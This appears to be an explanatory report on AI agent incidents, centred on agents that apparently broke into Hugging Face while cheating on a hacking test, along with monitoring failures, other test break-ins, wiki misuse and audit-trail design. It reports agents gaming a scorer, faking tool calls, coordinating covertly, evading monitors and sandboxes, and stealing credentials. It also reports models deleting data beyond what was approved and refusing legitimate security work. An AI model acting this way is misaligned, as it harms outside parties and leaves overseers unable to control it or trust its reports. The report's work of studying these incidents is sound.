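Forlini reports that Hugging Face corrected the timeline on 29 July to make clear that the agents had got into one Modal customer's application, which the customer had left open, and hadn't compromised Modal's infrastructure.

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. After OpenAI came forward, the security writer Bruce Schneier asked on his blog why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compared the attack with the Morris worm, an experimental program that got out of its author's control in 1988 and spread across the early internet. One reader replied that prosecutors had been able to prove intent in the Morris case, while OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness.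 Schneier also suggested that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis.

### Why commercial models refused to help

Hugging Face first tried to do its analysis with leading commercial models, which run on the provider's computers and which customers use over the internet. The July timeline identified these as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and according to Forlini they "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face eventually used GLM 5.2 for the analysis.

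The requests were refused because of the material Hugging Face was sending. To work out what the agents had done, a model had to read thousands of real attack commands and the malicious programs that went with them. Providers' safeguards block requests that look like hacking, and an attacker who wants help fixing a program might send much the same text as a victim who wants to know what the program did. Hugging Face said the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

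GLM 5.2 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, so no outside provider could block Hugging Face's requests. Hugging Face could also analyze the logs without sending them to another company, which mattered because they contained stolen credentials, some of which might still have worked.

Other people have had similar trouble with more routine security work. A letter in The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* describes a team that asked Claude Code, running Fable 5, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, to check its own open-source project for weaknesses. Both refused, one by stopping partway through and the other by proposing switching to a less capable model. Nobody had attacked the project, and security experts tell every developer to run such checks.

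### Do refusals put defenders at a disadvantage?

Hugging Face called the situation an asymmetry because its attacker followed no usage policy, while its own staff had to stop and find another model during the emergency. David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, argued more broadly that there is no reason to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese models will do anyway (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He pointed to a developer who said that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had fixed 15 critical security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused. This is one developer's account, not a controlled comparison, but it is consistent with what happened to Hugging Face.

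Sacks was writing before anyone outside the two companies knew who the attacker was. The agents were using OpenAI models whose refusals the company itself had reduced to measure how well they could hack. Hugging Face had wrongly suggested on 16 July that they were using either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model without any. The attack is therefore weak evidence about whether refusals stop criminals, who can't ask OpenAI to turn them off. It is much better evidence that refusals can get in a victim's way.

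The incident also gives some support to the case for refusals. One of the models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public with safeguards in place. With fewer safeguards, agents using it repeated one of the break-ins at Hugging Face and copied private data into a public dataset. A provider that let anyone use such a model without restrictions would give the same abilities to people who want to do damage. Asking users why they want help wouldn't prevent this reliably, because an attacker can easily claim to be investigating an attack.

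Anthropic had its own reasons to be careful and was unlikely to relax its rules on hacking. Gil recounts that the US government had recently ordered it to block foreign nationals from its most advanced models, citing national security. Anthropic suspended access worldwide until the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Fable 5 then became available with extra safeguards, less than two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

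Attackers can download GLM 5.2 too. If a free model can analyze an attack, it can presumably also help with one, so refusals by commercial models would mainly inconvenience people who follow the rules. This argument is good for tasks that open-weight models already do well, which seem to include sorting through a log of attack commands. It is weaker for finding new weaknesses in well-defended systems, where a more capable model could give an attacker help that free models don't.

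Hugging Face wrote that its experience with refusals was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. The company has an interest in this advice because it hosts open-weight models, including GLM 5.2. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, used the incident to argue for broad access to AI for every defender. But the advice is sensible even for someone who doesn't share his views, because running your own model also keeps stolen credentials from spreading further.

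Providers can reduce the problem by vetting customers in advance. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives approved security teams more freedom to use its models for this kind of work, and OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to the programme after the attack. This seems the fairest compromise, since a provider can keep refusing strangers while helping people it has checked. The main weakness is that a company applying only after it discovers an intruder may wait too long for an answer, and small firms are the least likely to have applied beforehand. Approved customers would also have to keep sending their logs to someone else's computers.

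For those reasons, a model that a company can run itself remains useful even if vetting works well. That option may not remain available either. Axios reported in July that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models. Depending on its terms, such a ban could have left Hugging Face without a capable model that would read the 17,000 log entries.

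## Why did OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, and who noticed?

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat on a hacking test. Many had tasks that were probably impossible, and they were looking for data that would show them how to get a passing score anyway. OpenAI stored records of most of what the agents did, but nobody there realized its agents were behind the attack until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had cut them off.

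OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. The same day, METR, which evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The reports agree on most of the facts, but only OpenAI's covers how the company missed the attack.

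### A test with impossible tasks

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and has to use that weakness to break in and retrieve a flag, a piece of data that proves it succeeded. Under the instructions, agents were to use only the specified weakness and would fail if they got the flag another way. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards against hacking.

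Some weaknesses don't give an attacker a way to the flag. According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be broken into as intended. OpenAI found that its models had never produced a correct answer for 198 of the tasks, or 22 percent. This figure may be lower because OpenAI counted any correct flag, however the agent got it.

On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with enough computing budget to run for days. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. But the sandboxes shared a service for installing software, and agents found ways to use it to leave each other messages and reach the internet. Late on 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task posted a request for help. Within hours, more than 50 agents were using the same message board.

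They worked out the formula that ExploitGym uses to generate its flags, which let them cheat on every task by calculating the flag without breaking into anything. *Brief independent investigation* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that finding the formula took them no more than four hours.

Any agent could then have submitted its flag and passed, because OpenAI's version of the test checked only whether the flag was correct. But the agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected a second check, in which another AI model would read the record of each agent's work and reject a flag that came from cheating. They didn't know that OpenAI wasn't running this check, so they spent the next few days trying to fool it.

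### What the agents hoped to find

The agents tried several approaches, such as swapping the target programs for easier ones and faking the record of their own actions. This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face after one agent noticed that the site hosted records of another model's attempts at CyberGym, which has many of the same tasks. Only people with the owner's approval could open the records, so the agent asked on the message board for Hugging Face credentials. Another agent found some on 10 July, and the break-in followed the next day.

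Records like these might contain solutions or show how the scorer, the program that marks the test, worked. To find out which mattered more, METR studied 100 agents that joined the attack during the peak hour for joining. An AI model read each agent's reasoning, the text a model writes before it acts, and labelled its motives. It found that 97 agents were interested in the scorer, 89 were interested in solutions or records of other attempts, 66 were looking for infrastructure or credentials that the agents could share, and 21 wanted to help other agents.

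When limited to one main motive per agent, the labelling model picked the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and they believe the two motives often overlapped. But the result makes sense, because most of the agents already had their flags and would have had little reason to continue if they only wanted the answer.

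OpenAI's explanation changed over the summer. On 21 July, OpenAI wrote that the models had been "hyperfocused on finding a solution". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary that accompanied the August report, still describes looking up solutions as a main cause. It adds that in many cases, agents kept working on the attack days after they had found the correct flag, because of their beliefs about the scorer. It also confirms that the attack did not improve their scores.

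Many agents didn't have a clear plan. The one that first ran commands on a Hugging Face server had reasoned that the logs of earlier attempts at its task "could have novel exploration" even if every attempt had failed. Others hoped that Hugging Face's servers ran part of the test, but found no sign of this.

### What the numbers count

According to METR, about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, a small minority of those OpenAI launched. Most of the others probably never found the board, so their absence from it doesn't show that they chose to behave.

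The 1,200 agents posted over 70,000 messages and files. Each post had to be short, so agents cut files into hundreds or thousands of pieces, and the investigators reassembled them from about 1.2 million entries. Much of the material had nothing to do with Hugging Face. Even on the afternoon of 11 July, when most agents on the board had joined the attack, about 40 percent of the messages and files were about something else.

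The figure of about 700 attackers comes from an AI model that searched the agents' transcripts, the stored records of their reasoning and actions. It includes agents that took part only briefly and agents that only helped, for example by looking for leaked credentials, so it doesn't mean that 700 agents got into Hugging Face's servers. Most agents that knew about the attack joined it. Of 533 that were active on the board at the time, over 90 percent took part.

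About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's share may be smaller only because it powered fewer of the agents in the test, so it wasn't necessarily less likely to attack.

A few agents directed much of the work. One sent hundreds of assignments to others, mostly on ways to fool the scorer. Some recruited others for experiments that were likely to make those agents fail their own tasks, arguing that the results would help everyone else. OpenAI had trained the internal model to work with other agents through an official tool, which may be why these agents readily took instructions from unfamiliar agents.

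Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One continued, reasoning that its task was impossible and that its "peers" were "doing it". Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until a third agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. A few refused, including one that called the activity malicious and took no part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it thought this would manipulate a real person, though it had probably joined the hacking.

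The investigators also searched every transcript for agents that thought of warning a human. They found between three and six that considered it and none that tried. One agent decided that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task. Another wrote "We can notify? No user", meaning there was nobody in the conversation to tell. OpenAI hadn't given the agents an obvious way to report a problem, and these agents didn't look for one.

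### How reliable is the investigation?

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most far too long to read by hand, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to search them twelve times, each time for a different behaviour, such as deceiving humans. It listed the relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. More AI agents then studied the highest-rated passages and a random sample of the others and wrote summaries, and the investigators checked what they could.

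Sol was an awkward choice because it had also powered some of the attackers. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. For example, the agent that submitted the draft change to Hugging Face's private code had given it a harmless-sounding title, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators noticed that mistake but expect they missed others, and they can't rule out that Sol lied to them. Their count of agents on the message board is therefore more trustworthy than their finding that agents rarely tried to hide from people, which depends much more on Sol's judgment.

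To test whether they had enough transcripts, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent behind each one. They found it for 99. An earlier collection of about 285 transcripts had covered only around 30 percent of the agents' activity. OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting the investigators back and giving them the rest.

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 percent, contained tool calls that agents had faked. An agent could make it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. All the fakes the investigators found were small tests by agents hoping to deceive the scorer, though more skilful fakes would have been harder to find. The preparations for each fake were still visible in the transcript, and no agent seems to have managed to change earlier entries.

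OpenAI also decided what the investigators could look at. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period they examined as 7 to 13 July. That period formally began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the agents' training, their later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or how the company detected and handled the incident. As a result, nobody outside OpenAI has published an independent check of the company's account of its own monitoring.

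The investigators couldn't run the internal model, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. OpenAI also limited them to 30 word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning. They write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They admit that they made some wording and redaction decisions so as not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

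A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, the report's copy on the forum LessWrong, called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board gets when it investigates a US plane crash. METR has also asked for more access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data. These experts could then test, for instance, whether the same model still attacks other systems when its task is solvable.

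### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had AI monitors that read agents' reasoning and flag anything worrying. It used them on many of its training runs and most of its staff's coding agents, but not on this test, so the transcripts were saved without anything checking them for signs of trouble. Most of the warnings OpenAI received came from ordinary security and maintenance systems, which can detect unusual network traffic but not what an agent is trying to do.

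| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| **Late May** | A team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders handling the July incident still didn't know about the board |
| **27 June** | A security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff traced this to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
| **5 July** | An alert followed a crash of the shared software service, which agents had taken over | Staff rebuilt the service, which erased the message board, and restarted tests on 7 July |
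| **19 July** | A security tool flagged unusual requests linked to the same service | Staff stopped ExploitGym and made the connection to Hugging Face the next day |

The June alert was probably the best chance to prevent the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face, responders found them using an improvised message board to move through the network. Yet OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with the crash on 5 July didn't know about the board or see why communication between agents mattered.

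This may explain why OpenAI restarted the tests so quickly. Staff removed the flaw that agents had used to take over the service, but they seem to have treated the incident as a software problem. The agents still behaved the same way and were back on the internet within a day or so of the restart.

The alert on 19 July wasn't about Hugging Face either. By then agents were breaking into OpenAI's own research systems, and OpenAI found the link to Hugging Face only when the two companies compared stolen credentials. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI took an entire week to realize that its agents were responsible. That is correct if counted from the end of the attack, but OpenAI made the connection nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and twelve days after they first reached the internet from the rebuilt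 service.

There is no evidence that agents spent months planning the attack on Hugging Face. The message boards went back to May, but the first note was a request for a file missing from an unrelated task. Some coverage makes the warning period sound more sinister than it was. For example, Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), reporting on a talk by OpenAI staff in August, describes agents working together for months before the attack.

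### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires its AI monitors on all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For its newer Astra models, the rule also covers any other work with tools. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when a monitor flags something. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and if staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The company is also building a way to shut down a test automatically if nobody answers.

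The 30-minute rule addresses a real weakness in how staff responded to alerts. On 19 July the alert came at 12:03 UTC, but staff didn't begin stopping the test until 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security tools. If the rule had applied to that alert, staff would have paused the test before the agents read the secrets. It would also have made a difference on 27 June, when the alert was genuine and staff let the test run anyway. However, the rule only works if someone classes the alert as serious.

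OpenAI therefore also plans clearer rules about who must respond to an alert, who can stop a test and who can approve a restart. These rules address what went wrong in June and July more directly than new monitors do.

OpenAI writes that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved the monitors by studying this incident, so it was an easier test than a new incident would be. The agents' plans were also easy to detect because they wrote them down so openly. One agent even wrote "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" while considering whether to fake its record. A future model that kept its plans out of its reasoning would be harder to catch, although the monitors also read its tool calls.

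The company also made its sandboxes stricter. It removed the shared software service, barred high-risk work from reaching the internet even indirectly, and added a second, separate set of network controls in case the first fails. It locked away the internal model and paused some training. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

OpenAI is also expanding the training that rewards models for recognizing an impossible task and stopping, and teaching them to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them.

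### Was it the agents, the test or the sandbox?

The design of the test pushed agents towards cheating. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of ExploitGym but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. But an impossible task doesn't explain why an agent would break into another company's servers, especially when its instructions ruled out other ways of getting the flag and it could have stopped and reported that it was stuck.

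Similar behaviour had already appeared on tasks unrelated to hacking. In May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. According to OpenAI, it tried to trick the shared software service into fetching the files. Removing the impossible tasks from ExploitGym would have helped, but agents would still have run into broken tasks elsewhere. OpenAI admits it can't make sure every training task is solvable.

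The agents were able to reach Hugging Face because the sandbox was weak. OpenAI points out that they used previously unknown flaws in another company's software. That is a reasonable defence for the internet access but a poor one for the message board, which needed only the basic access that agents had for installing software. By 5 July, OpenAI also knew that agents had taken over the service once.

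The third possible cause is that the agents were misaligned, meaning that they pursued goals or used methods their developers didn't want. Agents that knew they were exceeding their task and carried on fit that description. OpenAI also found that it had accidentally rewarded this kind of behaviour. In one training task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program without seeing the original exploited a flaw to reach it, copied it and received a high reward. During one of the training runs behind the internal model, agents increasingly probed off-limits parts of their environment, and their unauthorized communication became more serious. These findings are embarrassing for OpenAI to admit, which makes them more believable.

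However, the agents' behaviour also depended on their setup. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave agents the standing instructions and software it uses in its products, and they became more than 100 times less likely to compromise other systems during ExploitGym tasks.

Agents had been setting up message boards since May, and several people at OpenAI told METR's investigators that the models had a general tendency to do so. This makes it hard to accept OpenAI's claim that the incident was an outlier that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and bad influence from other agents.

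In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that OpenAI wrongly treats the problem as "mostly prosaic". He also complains, correctly, that OpenAI's technical report contains almost none of the models' reasoning, though the company's summary from two days earlier quotes a good deal of it. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra gives her personal view that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one we get.

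OpenAI uses the phrase "warning shot" too, so the disagreement is mainly about what needs fixing. A better sandbox or a working monitor would probably have protected Hugging Face in July. The changes to training matter more for everyone else, because OpenAI's customers run its models on their own systems, where OpenAI controls neither the tasks nor the sandbox.

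## How common are harmful actions by AI agents?

Nobody knows how often AI agents do harm, because nobody counts how many are running and their owners rarely have to report accidents. The best available figures suggest that serious misbehaviour is rare in ordinary coding work and much more common when testers switch off a model's safeguards and ask it to hack. The dramatic cases Wizard Watcher cited are probably not typical of agent failures.

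In most known cases, either a business's own agent accidentally deleted data, as at PocketOS and Replit, or an agent broke into someone else's systems, as at Hugging Face. A business that uses agents mainly has to worry about deletions, because nearly all the known break-ins happened while AI developers or their partners were training or testing models.

### Accidental deletions

In July 2026, users complained that agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their files. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that one of these users acknowledged using full-access mode, which lets the agent run directly on the user's computer.

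Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, who said the company had investigated "a handful of reports" of file deletions. Most happened in full-access mode with no sandbox. To set up a temporary folder, the agent tried to change the setting that tells programs where the user's home folder is, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. That folder usually holds most of a person's own files, so this small error could cause severe damage.

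OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before it released GPT-5.6, and it describes one case in the model's system card, the safety document that accompanied the release. An employee had approved deleting three virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. The agent couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working folders. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be gone.

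### Break-ins during tests

Anthropic has disclosed four incidents, which took place between January and July 2026. All happened during hacking tests built by the same outside company, Irregular. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic gives the details in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September:

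- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had almost the same name as the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it realized they were real.
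- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

The Opus 4.7 case shows that a break-in can also destroy data.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. In September it withdrew part of that explanation because the models had played down a lot of evidence that they were on the real internet.

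Meta confirmed a similar incident on 5 August. Its Muse Spark model exploited a weakness in another company's systems after Irregular made a configuration error, according to Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Google confirmed similar incidents on 18 September. Willison (2026) quotes a report that Gemini got into three companies' systems in May during a test run by Irregular. It guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public code repository in the other two. Google said the model stopped each time it identified the company as real.

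OpenAI has also disclosed an Irregular test in which a model attacked a real website because the site's address matched that of a fictional target. Four leading developers have now had similar accidents, but they shared a testing company, so their cases are weaker evidence about AI models in general than four independent cases would be. The attack on Hugging Face is separate evidence, because OpenAI ran that test itself.

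### DseWiki

Agents can also do harm without deleting data or breaking into systems. Starting in May 2026, OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German programming site that anyone can edit. They used it as a message board to share ways of cheating on their tasks and hiding from human monitors. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

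The harm fell mostly on the site's moderator, who spent tens of hours over six weeks deleting pages by hand. Business Today (2026) reports that the agents noticed pages were disappearing in alphabetical order and made backups with names beginning "ZZZ".

Independent researchers known as the Nightingale collective discovered the edits in late August, and Reuters reported them on 4 September. Others then searched elsewhere. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. It also describes agents downloading public crime statistics from an FBI site, using access keys that people had left exposed online. Unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, these agents had permission to use the web.

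More cases became public in October. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found that OpenAI's agents had edited its wikis and tried unsuccessfully to exploit a note-taking tool. The New York Times reported that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the US State Department's website.

### How often agents misbehave

A few organizations have published figures with a known sample. They measure different things, so the results can't be averaged or ranked.

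| | Sample | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's internal monitoring** | Tens of millions of coding runs over five months | A moderate-severity alert | About 1,000 conversations, many of them deliberate tests |
| **OpenAI's test of destructive actions** | Tasks with changes planted to cause conflicts | Leaving the user's changes and data intact | Scores from 0.73 to 0.88 out of 1 |
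| **Anthropic's July review** | 141,006 hacking-test runs that might have had internet access | Getting into a real organization's systems | 6 runs |
| **UK AI Security Institute's test** | 122 attempts at two hacking challenges | Unsanctioned action on the live internet | 19 instances |

OpenAI's monitoring is the closest of these to ordinary use. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports figures that work out to less than one alert per 10,000 runs. No real conversation reached the highest level, meant for cases such as an agent pursuing a hidden plan. The monitor also caught every interaction that employees had reported separately, which is a good sign, but employees can report only what they notice. OpenAI's staff also probably supervise agents better than most customers do.

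In simulations of OpenAI's internal coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol took severe actions more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, though OpenAI calls the absolute rate low. OpenAI's system card defines a severe action as one that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

In the test of destructive actions, Sol scored 0.83 for leaving the user's work intact, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5. Luna, the smallest of the three GPT-5.6 models, scored 0.73. When the agent also had to complete the task correctly, Sol and GPT-5.5 both scored 0.44. OpenAI planted the conflicts to make mistakes likely, so the scores are useful for comparing models but not for predicting how often an agent will destroy work in ordinary tasks.

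The measured rate of harmful actions depends heavily on which runs are counted. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) found three incidents involving six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. That search missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs in total, or about one in 69 million. The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower because the wider search included many runs that had nothing to do with hacking, not because the models had become safer.

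The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found about one instance for every six attempts. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' safeguards against hacking. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It sent the project's maintainers deceptive emails and created a second account to vouch for its own work. As far as the institute knows, none of the attempts caused real harm. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets under these conditions, and he is probably right. The result is a reason to isolate such tests, but it is weak evidence of how an agent would behave while fixing a booking page.

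### Why press reports don't give a rate

Calculating the accident rate requires the number of runs as well as the number of accidents, and news stories rarely include the number of runs. Even a very low rate can produce a steady supply of stories. If one run in a million deleted something important, tens of millions of runs would cause tens of deletions. Reporters would write about the worst ones, and an agent that erased an afternoon's work would probably get no attention.

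The number of accidents is uncertain too, because companies largely decide what the public hears about them. Google knew about Gemini's break-ins in July but disclosed them only after The Wall Street Journal asked. Google said the break-ins didn't warrant disclosure because the model had stopped and done no harm. OpenAI confirmed the DseWiki incident only after Reuters had reported it. *Another Rogue OpenAI Agent Swarm Went Undisclosed* (Wright, 2026) relays Reuters' report that some OpenAI researchers already knew about the incident and wanted to investigate further, but that colleagues, including some on the legal team, suppressed the effort. OpenAI denied that its legal team had done so.

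Victims can't be relied on to report break-ins either. Anthropic reached two of the three organizations affected by its first three incidents, and neither had noticed anything. If Anthropic hadn't searched its transcripts, those break-ins might never have become public. A company that searches thoroughly and publishes the results will therefore appear to have more accidents than a competitor that doesn't look.

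No US law required OpenAI to disclose the DseWiki incident, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). In August the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called, in a letter about Meta's incident, for federal disclosure obligations for tests of the most advanced models. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the worst within two days. The European Commission has confirmed receiving a report from OpenAI about the wiki.

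However, this doesn't give the public a full count. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the reports go to the authorities, and that a dormant wiki full of agents' messages doesn't fit neatly into any of the law's categories.

Incident databases collect publicly known cases, but their totals are unreliable. The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database, for example, can't include cases that nobody disclosed. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor with AI-generated summaries, and it has counted the DseWiki incident more than once. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) wrongly dates the edits to spring 2024, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) wrongly dates their start to May 2023.

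The monitor can also undercount incidents. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) is a single entry, but it covers deletions that affected users around the world. Counting entries would therefore give one wiki more incidents than all of those users combined. The AI Incident Database's *DSEWiki* page is more precise, listing the wiki as one incident with two reports.

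Surveys could find accidents that never reach the press, but the available figures mostly come from companies that sell related products. CYGNVS (2026) announced a "200% surge in AI incidents" when it launched a product for managing them. Its definition of an incident includes bias and hallucinations (false statements by a model) as well as runaway agents. Vorlon, which makes a "flight recorder" for AI agents, claims that 86.8 percent of security teams can't see what data AI tools exchange with their other online software (Help Net Security, *Vorlon adds forensics and response to secure AI agents*).

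IDC (2026), a market research firm that sells technology advice, writes that 60 percent of security leaders lack basic controls for containing agents and that 35 percent couldn't shut down a rogue one. It doesn't give a sample size with these figures. Even if the figures are accurate, they measure how well companies have prepared, and a company with no controls may never have had an accident.

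## How does an audit trail for AI agents work?

An audit trail needs a recorder that writes an entry for each action an agent takes, and it usually also needs a way to detect later changes to those entries. The recorder matters more, because an unaltered log can still be missing the command that caused the damage.

It is unclear how Wizard Watcher's product does either job, but anyone can read the code of halo-record, a free package for companies that sell AI agents to other businesses. Its author, Brian Kuan, used to work at Vanta, which helps businesses meet security standards. Zorz (2026) explains in *Halo-record* that when a security team asks what an agent did with the customer's data, the seller usually answers with a paragraph about itself. With halo-record, the seller can send a log that the customer can check.

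### What each entry should contain

Suppose the agent that was fixing a slow booking page deletes a table from the firm's database. A useful entry would look something like this:

| Field | Example | What it tells an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| **Time** | 14:02:07 UTC, 3 March | What happened just before and after, in this log and others |
| **Agent and model version** | Booking assistant 2.1, with the exact name of the model | Whether a recent update could explain the behaviour |
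| **Who authorized the work** | Maria, through the support desk | Who set the task and what she asked for |
| **Credential** | The token named "reporting-2" | Whether the agent used access meant for something else |
| **Tool call and inputs** | Delete the table "bookings_old" in production | Exactly what the agent requested |
| **Result** | Success, 41,200 rows deleted | What the firm has to restore |
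| **Approval** | None requested | Whether anyone had a chance to stop it |

Published designs cover most of this. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes eight fields, with separate ones for the action the model proposed and the command that ran. The two can differ if other software changes the command before it runs, or if an agent misreports what it did, as some of OpenAI's agents tried to do. The design also records which documents the agent had read, which could help an investigator trace a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions to the agent in a web page or file.

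Fixed fields also make a log much easier to search. When the researchers looked for particular safety checks, every result from a field search was relevant, compared with about one in 77 from a plain text search. They used artificial logs and asked questions that suited their fields, so the gap would probably be smaller in practice.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard format with 12 mandatory fields. The format requires the agent's software version but leaves the model's name optional, which is a strange choice because a new model can change an agent's behaviour while the rest of its software stays the same. The proposal is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It has no official standing and expires in February 2027.

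Neither proposal has a separate general field for the credential, although the choice of token was one of the strangest parts of the PocketOS deletion. A log should store the credential's name or fingerprint, never the credential itself. Otherwise, anyone who can read the log can use the credential to get into the firm's systems.

Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's reasoning. They argue that its form varies between models, that it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that a model's provider may forbid customers to log it. These concerns are fair, but leaving out the reasoning makes it harder to find out why an agent acted as it did. METR's investigators relied on reasoning text to work out why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and they would have learned much less from a list of commands. An operator that is allowed to keep the reasoning probably should,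 with tighter limits on who can read it.

The recorder also has to write the entry at the right time. If it writes only after an action finishes, an action that crashes the machine may leave no trace. An entry written afterwards also can't prove that anyone checked the action beforehand. Sharif's format therefore labels each entry as written before, during or after the action. It requires an entry before any change to outside data for systems that the EU classes as high-risk. But the recorder applies the label itself, so a dishonest operator could backdate an entry. A timestamp from an outside service would help, because an investigator could compare it with the time in the database's log.

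### Where to record

An operator can record an agent's actions in the program that runs the agent, at a gateway that passes requests from the agent to its tools, or in the system that receives the requests.

| Place | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent's own program** | The task, the model's proposed action and any approval | What a script does after the agent starts it; anything an intruder switches off |
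| **A gateway** | Every request that passes through, even if the agent's program is faulty | Requests that take another route; work on the agent's own machine |
| **The target system** | What happened to the data, whichever route the request took | The task, the model and the approval; often which agent it was |

Halo-record normally runs inside the agent's program. A developer only has to add one line of Python, and the package then records each tool call. But because the recorder is part of the program it monitors, it could be turned off by an intruder who takes over the machine or by an agent that can change the program's files.

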